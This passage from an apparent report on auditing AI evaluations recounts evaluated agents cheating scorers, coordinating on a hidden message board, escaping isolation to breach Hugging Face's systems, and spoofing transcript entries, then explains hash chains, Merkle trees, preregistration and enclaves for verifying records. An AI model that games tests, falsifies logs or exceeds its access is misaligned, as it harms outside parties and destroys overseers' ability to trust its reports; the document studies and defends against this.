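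If METR counts cheating as failure, it may be too harsh, because a model may take a shortcut on a task it could have solved honestly. If METR counts cheating as success, it gives the model credit for exploiting a flaw that may not exist outside the test. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The Decoder reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, so there is little other evidence about tasks of that length.

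The constructed example works the same way on a smaller scale. Suppose reviewers find that the agent cheated in ten of its 180 successes, each on a different task that it had solved in all five attempts.

| Treatment | Success rate | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 180/250 = 72% | 20/50 = 40% |
| Count as failures | 170/250 = 68% | 10/50 = 20% |
| Leave out | 170/240 = 71% | 10/40 = 25%, without the ten affected tasks |

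The average changes by at most four points, while pass^5 can fall by half. CAISI suggests that evaluators may be able to discard cheating attempts if they are rare, but should consider scoring them as failures if they are common. Either way, publishing the number of cheating attempts and the results under each treatment lets readers choose the assumption they find most reasonable.

METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far beyond the best existing models, but it based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, not on these numbers. METR also disclosed that its agreement with OpenAI required the company to review and approve the post. It says it didn't change any conclusions because of the review, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information.

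### How the Hugging Face breach came to light

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet attacked the systems of Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. They had coordinated on an improvised message board inside one of OpenAI's internal services. OpenAI published a technical report in August that shows how many warnings came before the company understood what had happened:

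| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and gaining internet access that it shouldn't have |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an evaluation whose agents are using a message board; the on-call staff advise that the run doesn't have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have compromised the service; OpenAI takes it offline and keeps its storage |
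| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and informs Hugging Face |

OpenAI had seen message boards weeks before the attack. But according to its report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know in early July that the agents had a message board, or why it mattered. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs could have led to an earlier response.

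Contact with the victim, Hugging Face, helped OpenAI make the connection. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software developer Willison (2026), draws on a conference talk by OpenAI. It reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials OpenAI had found in its internal investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

CyberScoop reports that OpenAI later ran its automatic review system on a set of the stored transcripts to test whether it would have caught the incident. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. This is evidence that the transcripts contained visible warning signs, but a test on transcripts from a known attack doesn't measure how many false alarms the system would raise in ordinary evaluations, where many agents are supposed to behave like hackers. OpenAI now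 plans to alert staff within 30 minutes of a detected problem and to pause the work automatically if nobody resolves it.

### The records that outside reviewers had

OpenAI also invited outside reviewers. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) after spending six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their main sources were a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, which providers often withhold.

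The reviewers read transcripts that OpenAI supplied, rather than choosing them directly from its systems. On the first two visits they worked with about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They could use this set to learn how the attack happened, but not what share of agents joined it, because agents that stayed out were less likely to be included. After METR pointed out these limits, OpenAI ran a broader search for agents that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. METR substantially revised its report after each return visit.

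From the fuller records, METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. An internal research model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered about 5%. Based on the agents' reasoning, METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked and were less interested in stealing answers.

Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could have solved as instructed. The benchmark's developers estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of its target programs. Kirgis and colleagues found the same kind of problem in τ-bench, but the consequences here were much worse. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in a forbidden way. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't built that check. An agent could therefore have passed by submitting a correct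 answer it got by cheating, and only the transcript would have shown how it got the answer.

METR checked how complete its data was by taking 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this it estimates that the agents in its dataset wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. But most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' computers had been reset, and some ended early. METR therefore thinks it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

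This check requires a second record outside the transcripts. It also misses messages that agents sometimes sent elsewhere, because the sample couldn't include them. METR's searches suggest that those messages were a small minority.

The transcripts had start and end times but no times for individual actions. The reviewers reconstructed these and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The detailed timeline in METR's report is therefore partly an estimate. One outside record matches it. Hugging Face reports that it cut off the attackers' access on 13 July, when the transcripts also show the agents losing access.

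### False entries written by the agents

In this incident, the tested agents themselves put false entries in the record, whereas in the earlier examples it was someone holding the file who could alter the log. Some agents found a way to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST".

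METR found clear evidence of such entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, and the steps that set them up were visible in the transcripts. The agents' reasoning suggests that the entries were meant to fool the automatic scorer, not human investigators.

But 96 is a minimum, because METR used AI readers to search for the false entries, and a manual check found several that the readers had missed. A more skilful falsification would also be harder to detect. METR argues that if agents had managed to hide all evidence of what they did, it would expect to see some partly successful attempts too, and it found none. This is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a successful attempt.

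The message board has a similar weakness. According to OpenAI, by 19 July agents had gained administrator permissions on the system that ran the service, and OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July. METR saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed. It considers important changes unlikely but can't rule them out. An earlier copy outside the agents' reach would have helped settle this.

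Both cases weaken an assumption behind most transcript review, that the harness faithfully records what a tool did. The harness can record only what the tool's software returns. If an agent gains control of that software, the evaluator needs evidence from another source, such as the target computer or the network. The risk is much lower in ordinary evaluations. In Mei Davis's task, the agent can only send messages and call the shop's fifteen functions, so it has no obvious way to alter how the harness records its messages or calls.

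### What the reviews left open

Many of the 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long, too much for a person to read in six days, so METR had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This cost about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI supplied. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, and the reviewers could check only part of it.

Some of the errors they caught were serious. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an attacking agent's deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive. METR found that the analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, so its report may describe those agents' motives too kindly.

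The analysis also had an unusual conflict of interest, because METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to investigate other copies of the same model. METR noticed no deliberate deception in the analysis but isn't confident it would have noticed any. Using several reader models, as CAISI did, might have reduced this risk, especially if they came from different companies.

OpenAI set several other limits on the review. METR examined the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards of May and the agents' later activity in OpenAI's own systems. The review also did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, although METR mentions reports of similar message boards among other companies' agents.

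OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR admits that its wish to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside reviewers influenced some decisions about wording and redactions, but it stands by its findings.

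The two August reports are not fully independent. METR's investigation informed OpenAI's report, and both rely on records that OpenAI collected. Their agreement on which models were involved is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate records. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims.

METR also couldn't test its explanations by rerunning the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR could read an agent's stated reasons for joining the attack, but it couldn't change the instructions or give the agent a solvable task to see whether it would still join.

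## Detecting changes to a stored record

METR couldn't rule out changes to the agents' message board because it had no earlier copy to compare with. A team can avoid this problem by giving outsiders a short fingerprint of its log, without handing over the log itself. If anyone later changes the log, it will no longer match the fingerprint.

### Hashes and hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash. The same file always has the same hash, and changing a single character produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a reviewer who has the original log's hash can tell whether the current file is identical to the original.

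A hash chain does this for a log that is still growing. The hash of each entry covers the entry's content and the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel r_i)$$

Here *H* is the hash function, *r_i* is entry number *i*, and ∥ joins two values end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value *h*₀, such as zero.

A toy hash function with only 1,000 possible values shows how this works. It multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds 101 times the entry, and keeps the last three digits. Suppose a log records three attempts at Mei Davis's task, and each entry is the attempt number followed by the score. The entry 20 then means that attempt 2 failed. Someone changes it to 21:

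| Attempt | Original entry | Original hash | Entry after the change | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 111 | 11 | 111 |
| 2 | 20 | 127 | 21 | 228 |
| 3 | 31 | 830 | 31 | 567 |

If the person changes only the score, the stored hash, 127, doesn't match the recomputed hash, 228. If they also replace 127 with 228, the third entry fails the check, because its stored hash, 830, depends on 127. To hide the change, they have to replace every hash from the altered entry onward.

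### Rebuilding the whole chain

AuditWeave is a small Python library that keeps a log of this kind. Nakrani (2026) reports in *AuditWeave* that recording an event takes 22.42 microseconds, compared with 0.24 microseconds for adding it to an ordinary list. Recording the 5,000 model calls in the earlier example would take about 0.11 seconds, which is negligible next to the time the model needs to answer.

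Nakrani also tampered with logs in 2,000 random trials, 500 each for editing an entry, swapping two entries, deleting one and inserting a false one. AuditWeave detected the tampering in all 2,000. Nakrani acknowledges that this result follows from the design of a hash chain, so the trials mainly check the code for bugs.

The trials don't include the most important attack, in which someone who controls the only copy changes an entry and then recomputes all the later hashes. In the toy example, the new chain ends in 567 and passes every check. The low overhead also makes forgery fast. At the speed Nakrani measured for a log of 100,000 events, building a new chain would take about four seconds. Someone can also cut entries off the end of a simple chain and leave a shorter chain that is still valid.

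Only someone who still has the old final hash, 830, can detect either change. Nakrani acknowledges that an attacker can rebuild the chain. The solution is to send the final hash to an outside service, which Nakrani leaves to future work.

### One hash for 250 transcripts

A Merkle tree also reduces a whole log to one hash, and it makes individual entries easier to check. For the 250 transcripts in the example, the team would build one like this:

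1. Hash each transcript, and add six blank entries to make 256.
2. Join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, which gives 128 new hashes.
3. Repeat until only one hash is left, which is called the root.

A change to any transcript changes the root. To prove that transcript 3 belongs to the set, the team supplies the transcript and eight hashes: those of transcript 4 and of the groups 1–2, 5–8, 9–16, 17–32, 33–64, 65–128 and 129–256. The reviewer hashes transcript 3, combines the result with each of the eight in turn, and compares the final value with the published root. The reviewer doesn't need to see any other transcript.

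Eight hashes are enough for up to 256 transcripts, because 2⁸ is 256, and doubling the number of transcripts adds only one more hash. *Right to History* (2026) cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which the proof for a log of 80 million events is only about 3 kilobytes.

### Committing now and disclosing later

A team can therefore publish the root on the day the run ends and keep the transcripts private, perhaps because they contain test questions or dangerous information. If the team later shows some of them to a reviewer, the reviewer can check that they are the original versions.

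In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) studied whether language models give stable rankings when used as judges. They withheld the providers' raw responses but published a hash of every withheld file. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for logging the actions of AI agents, uses hashes in place of sensitive values, so that someone can disclose a value later even though the log doesn't store it.

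The reviewer should choose which transcripts to see, because the team could otherwise pick the most flattering ones. Suppose the team publishes the root and then a table with the result of every attempt, in which it has changed 15 failures to successes. If the reviewer asks for one of those 15, the team has two bad options. An altered transcript won't match the root, and the original contradicts the table. With 20 transcripts chosen at random, the chance of including at least one of the 15 is

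$$1 - \binom{235}{20} \Big/ \binom{250}{20} \approx 0.72$$

and it takes about 45 transcripts to raise the chance to 95%.

Hashing doesn't hide short or predictable entries well. If an entry contains only a task number and a score of 0 or 1, anyone can hash both possible entries and see which one matches. The team can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and revealing that number only when it discloses the entry.

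### Where to put the hash

The hash protects the log only if someone other than the team can vouch for it. There are four common ways to arrange this or to protect the log itself, and each requires the reviewer to trust someone:

| Method | What it adds | Whom the reviewer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Outside timestamp | Proof that the hash existed by a certain time | The timestamping service, its clock and its key |
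| Digital signature | Proof that the holder of a certain key approved the record | The key holder |
| Public append-only log | A public history that nobody can quietly rewrite | The log's operator, or independent witnesses |
| Write-once storage | A copy that nobody can change or delete for a set period | The storage company, and whoever chose the settings |

To get a timestamp, the team sends the hash to a timestamping service, which returns a signed statement of the hash and the time. The service never receives the transcripts. The usual format is an internet standard called RFC 3161. *Mandato* notes that EU law presumes the integrity of records with a "qualified" timestamp or seal. But a timestamp shows only that the record existed by that time, so the outputs may be much older. A team could also get timestamps for ten versions of its log and later show only the one it prefers.

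An outsider can't rebuild a signed chain without the private key, but the key holder can still sign a new version. The reviewer should also get the public key from somewhere other than the log file, because a forger can put their own key there. NovaFabric, an open-source recorder for agents, can require two different keys to approve a record, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out that one person may hold both.

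Public logs make it harder to keep several versions, because anyone can see what the team has entered. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. The log's operator regularly signs a new root, and a short proof shows that the new log still contains everything in the old one. A dishonest operator could still show different histories to different people, so to prevent this NovaFabric also has independent witnesses sign each root. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) instead stores the root on a blockchain, which it describes as a public notary.

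Of the four methods, only write-once storage, such as Amazon's S3 Object Lock, protects the transcripts themselves from deletion. A hash can show that a transcript has changed, but nobody can reconstruct the original from it. With write-once storage, the team can still store a second version next to the first, so the reviewer should check when the team uploaded each one.

The team can change a record undetected until it sends out a hash that covers it. If it publishes the root only after the last attempt, it can change any attempt until then. If it sends the latest hash of a chain to a timestamping service after each attempt, it needs 250 timestamps but can change only the attempt in progress undetected.

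### Fixed-size evidence

The length of a log entry can reveal something about its content. In a hospital's log, a very long entry may mean that the system processed a medical image. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proposes evidence items that are all the same size. The software divides an event into a fixed number of fields, such as the input, output, model version and settings. It then hashes each field and signs the list of hashes. The items form a hash chain.

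Kao suggests 8 to 12 fields. An item with 12 hashes of 32 bytes each takes up 384 bytes plus the signature, however long the model's output is. The items contain no text, so the team has to store the transcripts separately.

Kao proves that an attacker without the key can't create a valid item for a new event without forging a signature or finding two inputs with the same hash (a hash collision). Kao also proves that two different sequences of items can't end in the same hash unless there is a collision. The proofs don't cover an attacker who steals the signing key while the system is running. They also don't rule out the key holder building a second chain with a different ending, so this design needs an outside record of the final hash as much as AuditWeave does. Kao recommends sending out a hash after every event for high-stakes decisions and after each batch for routine ones, since batching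 cuts the overhead by a factor of 10 to 100.

Creating an item took 28.4 microseconds on a single processor thread, but Kao measured this only with synthetic data. Kao's company has applied for patents on some implementation details.

### How mature these systems are

The cryptography for detecting changes is old and well understood. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) treats Merkle trees and signed roots as established technology, but the system it describes for recording an AI system's policy decisions has no public log service or witnesses.

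The products that apply these methods to AI records are much newer. AuditWeave, NovaFabric and Kao's design are described in preprints that report only their developers' own tests. NovaFabric rejected all three kinds of tampering in its tests. Its developer designed its evidence files so that outsiders can check them with standard software, but no independent reviewer has tried yet.

Some evaluation software doesn't sign its reports. The Evaluation Context Protocol is a proposed common format for testing agents built with different software. Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026) write in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* that the current release produces "unsigned JSON and HTML artifacts that any party in the chain could edit". They plan to add signatures, along with hashes of the test definition, the agent's version and the model identifiers. Their paper is also a preprint, with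 no controlled evaluation and no use at scale outside their own testing.

### What a sealed log can't show

A team can build a Merkle tree of its transcripts, get a timestamp for the root, sign it and put the files in write-once storage. Checks on this record show only that the files haven't changed since the team sealed them. If a script had made up the transcripts, every check would still pass. Both Nakrani and Seyedkazemi Ardebili state that their systems assume honest recording. To show that a particular model produced the text, a team needs other evidence, such as hardware attestation.

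A genuine log can also be missing events that were never recorded. NovaFabric drops or summarises events when its temporary storage is full, instead of delaying the agent. In tests with ten scenarios, it recorded every expected model call but captured only about 65% of the types of evidence each scenario should have produced. A seal protects the contents of such a record but can't show what is missing.

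If a team repeats an evaluation ten times and seals only the best run, the sealed log contains no evidence of this selective reporting.

### Registering runs in advance

Teams can narrow this gap by registering each run before it starts, in a public registry or with a trusted third party. For the run in the example, the entry might read, "Run 7: 50 tasks, five attempts each, gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, main result pass^5, timeouts count as failures." Every run number must later have a result or an explanation of why the run stopped. A reviewer who receives only the result of run 7 then knows to ask about runs 1 through 6.

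*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) recommends a similar step for public agencies that use AI to assess grant applications. The agency would sign a list of hashes of the approved model, scoring rules and prompt, and add the list to a public log before using any of them. Bicakci prefers that an independent body maintain the list, because an agency that maintains its own has a conflict of interest. The paper is also a preprint, and the proposal is so far only a design.

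Zhu and Zhang's study shows what registration can look like in practice. For one run they fixed a plan of 3,312 calls, with a limit of 3,632 including retries. Their software reserved a number before each call and wrote to the log before and after it. An interrupted run could resume only if the log matched the beginning of the plan exactly. Across the main study, they accounted for every attempted request:

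$$52{,}574 + 413 + 1 = 52{,}988$$

The first number is how many requests received a response, and the second is how many failed in transmission. The remaining request has a reserved number but no recorded outcome, which can happen if the program stops between those two steps. An ordinary log would have no record of this request.

Registration also prevented them from choosing a more flattering measure. They had decided in advance that at least 99% of repeated requests must produce exactly the same ranking the next day. Only 78 out of 100 did, so they reported the test as a failure. The top choice was the same in 95 cases, and 98.6% of pairwise comparisons agreed, so they could have called the judge nearly stable if they had chosen the measure afterwards.

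Zhu and Zhang's study also shows how registration can fall short. They fixed part of the plan for their second campaign only after seeing two early results, so they don't call that campaign fully preregistered. Nineteen early runs depended on settings files that were stored outside the run folders and later changed. The folder hashes didn't cover those files, so Zhu and Zhang treat any conclusions from those runs as exploratory. The study is a preprint, and outsiders can't read the withheld responses without asking for them.

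A team can change a registered plan if it records each change. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) reports 147 logged amendments and four faulty launches that the researchers stopped and redid. With so many amendments, a reader should check which ones came after the researchers had seen results.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that registration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because cost no longer discourages people from trying many versions. Some critics argue that registering such experiments is pointless. The paper's argument seems right to the extent that the registry is honest. But cheap runs also make it easy to cheat, since a team can run the evaluation secretly until it gets a good result, then register the plan.

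*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its method on 25 March 2026, along with a rule for choosing models that providers hadn't yet released. The first model to qualify was Grok 4.20, which the researchers used for the main test, followed by five others. They couldn't have chosen the method by trying it on an unreleased model, because nobody outside the provider could use one. This approach doesn't work for the many evaluations that have to test a model that is already available.

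Preregistration is still mostly voluntary. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues don't require it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, gives full credit on one criterion only if developers state whether they registered in advance how they would interpret the results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether a public or timestamped plan existed before the developers built the evaluation.

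### Comparing the log with the provider's records

A team can leave a run out of its own registry, so the reviewer needs a count from someone outside the team. The provider of a hosted model has one because it records requests for billing. Zhu and Zhang, for instance, treat the providers' billing statements as the authoritative record of their own spending.

Comparing the log with the provider's request count is easiest if the team uses a separate account for the evaluation. Suppose the log of the registered run has 5,000 successful calls and 60 failed ones, but the provider counts 10,060 requests on that account. The 5,000 requests missing from the log are enough for another complete run. They may have a harmless explanation, such as debugging, but the team should be able to produce logs for them.

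Comparing the log with the provider's records can also expose invented transcripts. If the log has 5,000 calls and the provider counts only 1,000 requests from the account, most of the outputs didn't come from live calls on that account. Matching individual request identifiers is a stronger check than comparing totals, because a team could make 5,000 unrelated calls to make the totals match.

A team can still hide a run by using a different account. If the model's weights are public, the team can also run the model on its own computers, and no provider will have a record. When an AI company evaluates its own model, it is both evaluator and provider, so its request records are of little use to the reviewer unless an outsider can inspect them directly.

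## Showing that a named model produced the output

An evaluator who calls a hosted model gets back only text and a model name, and the provider supplies both. The provider's billing records can confirm how many calls took place, but not which model answered them. Outside auditors typically see only this fixed interface and have no control over sampling or internal logs, according to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026).

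Providers have a financial motive to substitute models. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a provider that sends some requests to a cheaper model but bills them all at the advertised model's price. Nobody could detect this from a single response. Mistakes can have similar effects, and the model name did not reveal them in two cases described in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). A bug at Anthropic stopped its models from choosing the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks. At some companies hosting the open model Kimi K2, the model's tool use was only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version's.

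A provider could sign each reply, but *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that a signed receipt is only a statement by the party under suspicion. An evaluator can get better evidence by running the model in protected hardware, repeating part of the computation, or comparing many outputs statistically.

### Running the test in protected hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the processor isolates and encrypts so that even the machine's operator can't read or change what happens inside. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software the enclave started with. The attestation identifies that software by hashes, called measurements, and the signing key is meant never to leave the chip.

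Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to test a model when its provider and the auditor don't trust each other. The provider wants to keep the model's weights secret (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret. The protocol works like this:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and data.
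2. An enclave starts from a public software image. It creates a new pair of encryption keys and publishes an attestation that covers the image and the public key.
3. The provider and the auditor check this attestation against the measurements of an image they trust. The provider then encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only this enclave can open them.
4. The enclave decrypts both and runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps malicious code in the model or the test from interfering with the rest of the enclave.
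5. The enclave hashes the model and the test, signs a statement linking those hashes to the overall result, and shuts down. The statement goes into a public log.

People can later use the model in another enclave. That enclave stops if the model's hash differs from the audited one, and it signs each answer together with the prompt and the test result.

Schnabl and colleagues set six security goals:

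| Goal | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The attestation includes hashes of the model's weights and code |
| Audit verifiability | The result belongs to an approved version of the test |
| Confidentiality | The weights and the test data stay secret |
| Transparency | Anyone can look up the hashes and rebuild the enclave's software |
| Statelessness | Nothing from one user's session remains for the next |
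| Output verifiability | A user can check that an answer came from the audited model |

The threat model includes two kinds of attacker. One can intercept, alter or fake messages on the network. The other has physical access to the machine or control of it, and may copy its memory, return it to an earlier state or look for information that leaks through side effects such as timing. The model excludes attacks that only block the service.

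The enclave signs a single overall result. In the example run, a reviewer would have a signed 72% but no signature on the 250 transcripts, so the team should also have the enclave sign the transcripts' Merkle root. Step 5 of the published pseudocode signs the hashes of the model and the test but not the result. This is probably a mistake, because the text includes the result in the signed statement, but a team that copied the pseudocode would leave the score unsigned.

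### What the prototype cost

The prototype runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which use ordinary processors instead of GPUs. Memory was short, so Schnabl and colleagues quantised the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits, in this case four. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the enclave with three other setups:

| Setup | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge test |
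|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, same number of processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, same hourly price | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave itself reduced the speed by only about 10%, but it needed a larger machine, which roughly doubled the cost. Most of the extra cost came from running the model without a GPU. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives the overhead as 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but that is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave. At 1.84 tokens per second, a million tokens would take more than six days on one enclave, compared with less than an hour and a half on the GPU.

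The enclave doesn't seem to have lowered the accuracy, since the 4-bit model scored about the same in two runs without it. The 16-bit model did better, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to its precision and to how much text it could read at once. Their protocol has an optional first step in which an enclave quantises the full model and signs the hashes of both versions. This proves that the quantised version came from the full model, but the two may still get different scores.

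A GPU enclave could run the 16-bit version of this model. Schnabl and colleagues think this might cut the overhead to about five times, but they haven't tested it. They also note that the GPU enclaves available to them couldn't combine several GPUs, which very large models need. Some hosted models already run in enclaves. Bicakci mentions a Microsoft service that publishes which versions of the model, software and system prompt it has approved for its enclave. But *FlashProve-Next* notes that this kind of attestation depends on particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

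### What stays trusted

Attestation moves trust from the model's provider to the maker of the hardware, which in the prototype is Amazon. The verifier has to trust the maker's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to attack. Researchers have broken enclaves, for example with malicious interrupts or by making two memory addresses refer to the same place. Once an attack is known, verifiers can reject the vulnerable software versions, but they also have to decide what to do about results those versions signed earlier.

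One precaution is to run the test separately on hardware from several makers, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. But the provider and the auditor then have to put their secrets in every enclave, and one broken enclave is enough to leak them.

A hash also identifies only a file, so somebody still has to show that the file with this hash is the one OpenAI serves as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23. Otherwise a company could submit a special version for testing, much as Meta's Llama 4 score came from a version that people couldn't download. Schnabl and colleagues deal with this by attesting the deployed model too. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) explains that a matching hash is no evidence of how the company trained the model.

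In an agent evaluation, the enclave has to hold more than the model being tested. In Mei Davis's task, the shop's database is small enough to run there, but if the model that plays the customer runs elsewhere, the attestation doesn't cover the customer's messages.

### Recomputing part of an output

Someone who has the model's weights can check an output without special hardware by running the model on the recorded prompt and response. This is faster than generating the response again because the model can process a finished text all at once instead of one token at a time. In practice, it processes three to five times as many tokens per second this way.

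The verifier can't expect an exact match, because rounding differs between chips and batches. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at a temperature of zero gave 80 different outputs. The verifier therefore has to decide how much difference to accept.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the numbers that a model calculates on the way to its next token. Every 32 tokens, the provider saves a 258-byte fingerprint of the 128 largest activations in the last layer, because large activations are less sensitive to rounding than small ones. The verifier recomputes these activations and compares them with the fingerprint. Computers store each activation as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. At the usual 16-bit precision, the verifier accepts the fingerprint if at most 38 of the 128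 exponents differ and, where the exponents match, the mantissas differ by a mean of at most 10 and a median of at most 8.

The tests showed a wide gap between honest and altered runs:

| What changed between generation and checking | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Only the hardware or the software implementation | At most 28 |
| A hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
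| The model | At least 125 |

Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no misses, but they chose the thresholds after looking at the error statistics from some of the same tests, so the perfect score is weaker evidence of accuracy on new cases. They also expect small prompt changes and light fine-tuning to be much harder to detect. Their method only narrowly distinguished an 8-bit version of a model from the 16-bit one.

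A more serious problem is that the fingerprint shows only that the real model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A provider could generate answers with a cheap model, run the expensive one over them and save a valid fingerprint. A person could even write a perfect conversation with Mei by hand and fingerprint it the same way. Karvonen and colleagues describe the fingerprint as proof of "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity".

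### Checking the choice of each token

Karvonen and colleagues' own method, Token-DiFR, checks how the model chose its tokens. Many systems choose a token by adding a random number to the model's score for each candidate and taking the highest sum:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

Here *ℓ_i* is the model's score for token *i*, *T* is the temperature and *g_i* is the random number. The random numbers come from a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can recompute them. The verifier then measures how far the sum for the provider's token falls below the highest one. For one word in a message to Mei, with a temperature of 1, the sums might be:

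| Candidate | Model's score | Random number | Sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| return | 4.10 | 0.90 | 5.00 | 0 |
| refund | 3.60 | 1.38 | 4.98 | 0.02 |
| exchange | 2.00 | 0.20 | 2.20 | 2.80 |

If the provider's output has "refund" here, rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.02, but it couldn't plausibly explain a gap of 2.80. The verifier limits the effect of extreme gaps, averages over many tokens, and compares the result with the averages from honest runs.

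In tests on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. But a slightly altered model also picks the same token more than 95% of the time, so the verifier needs many tokens to tell the two apart. Token-DiFR separated a 4-bit version from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Reaching that length usually requires a batch of responses, so the test can't verify each one individually.

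The result also depends on which differences the verifier counts as honest. For the largest model, one common software package produced gaps as large as the 8-bit memory did, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main set of honest runs. When they combined runs on different GPUs for this model, the standard test could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Giving more weight to rare large gaps restored detection.

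Token-DiFR needs the weights, the seed and the provider's exact sampling method. At a temperature of zero, sampling uses no random numbers, so anyone can spot-check an open model without a seed. But a dishonest provider could serve the right model only at temperature zero and a cheaper one for all other requests.

Outsiders can't use these methods on closed models such as GPT-5.5 because they don't have the weights. Zero-knowledge proofs would solve this in principle by letting a provider prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the weights. Ong and colleagues estimate that an early system, zkLLM, would need about 23 days to prove a response of 2,000 tokens from a model with 13 billion parameters. *FlashProve-Next* reports that the most efficient known system takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to process the same text. The proofs also cover a version of the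 model that uses whole-number arithmetic, which isn't exactly the version that answers users.

### Testing from outside

Statistical tests need only ordinary access to the hosted model and a set of trusted outputs for comparison. In *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), the evaluator gives the same prompts to the hosted model and to a reference copy, samples several answers to each, and tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same model.

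Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage, and sampled an average of ten continuations per prompt from each model, with up to 50 tokens in each. They measured the similarity of two continuations by counting the positions where both have the same token. The distance between the models is then

$$D = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

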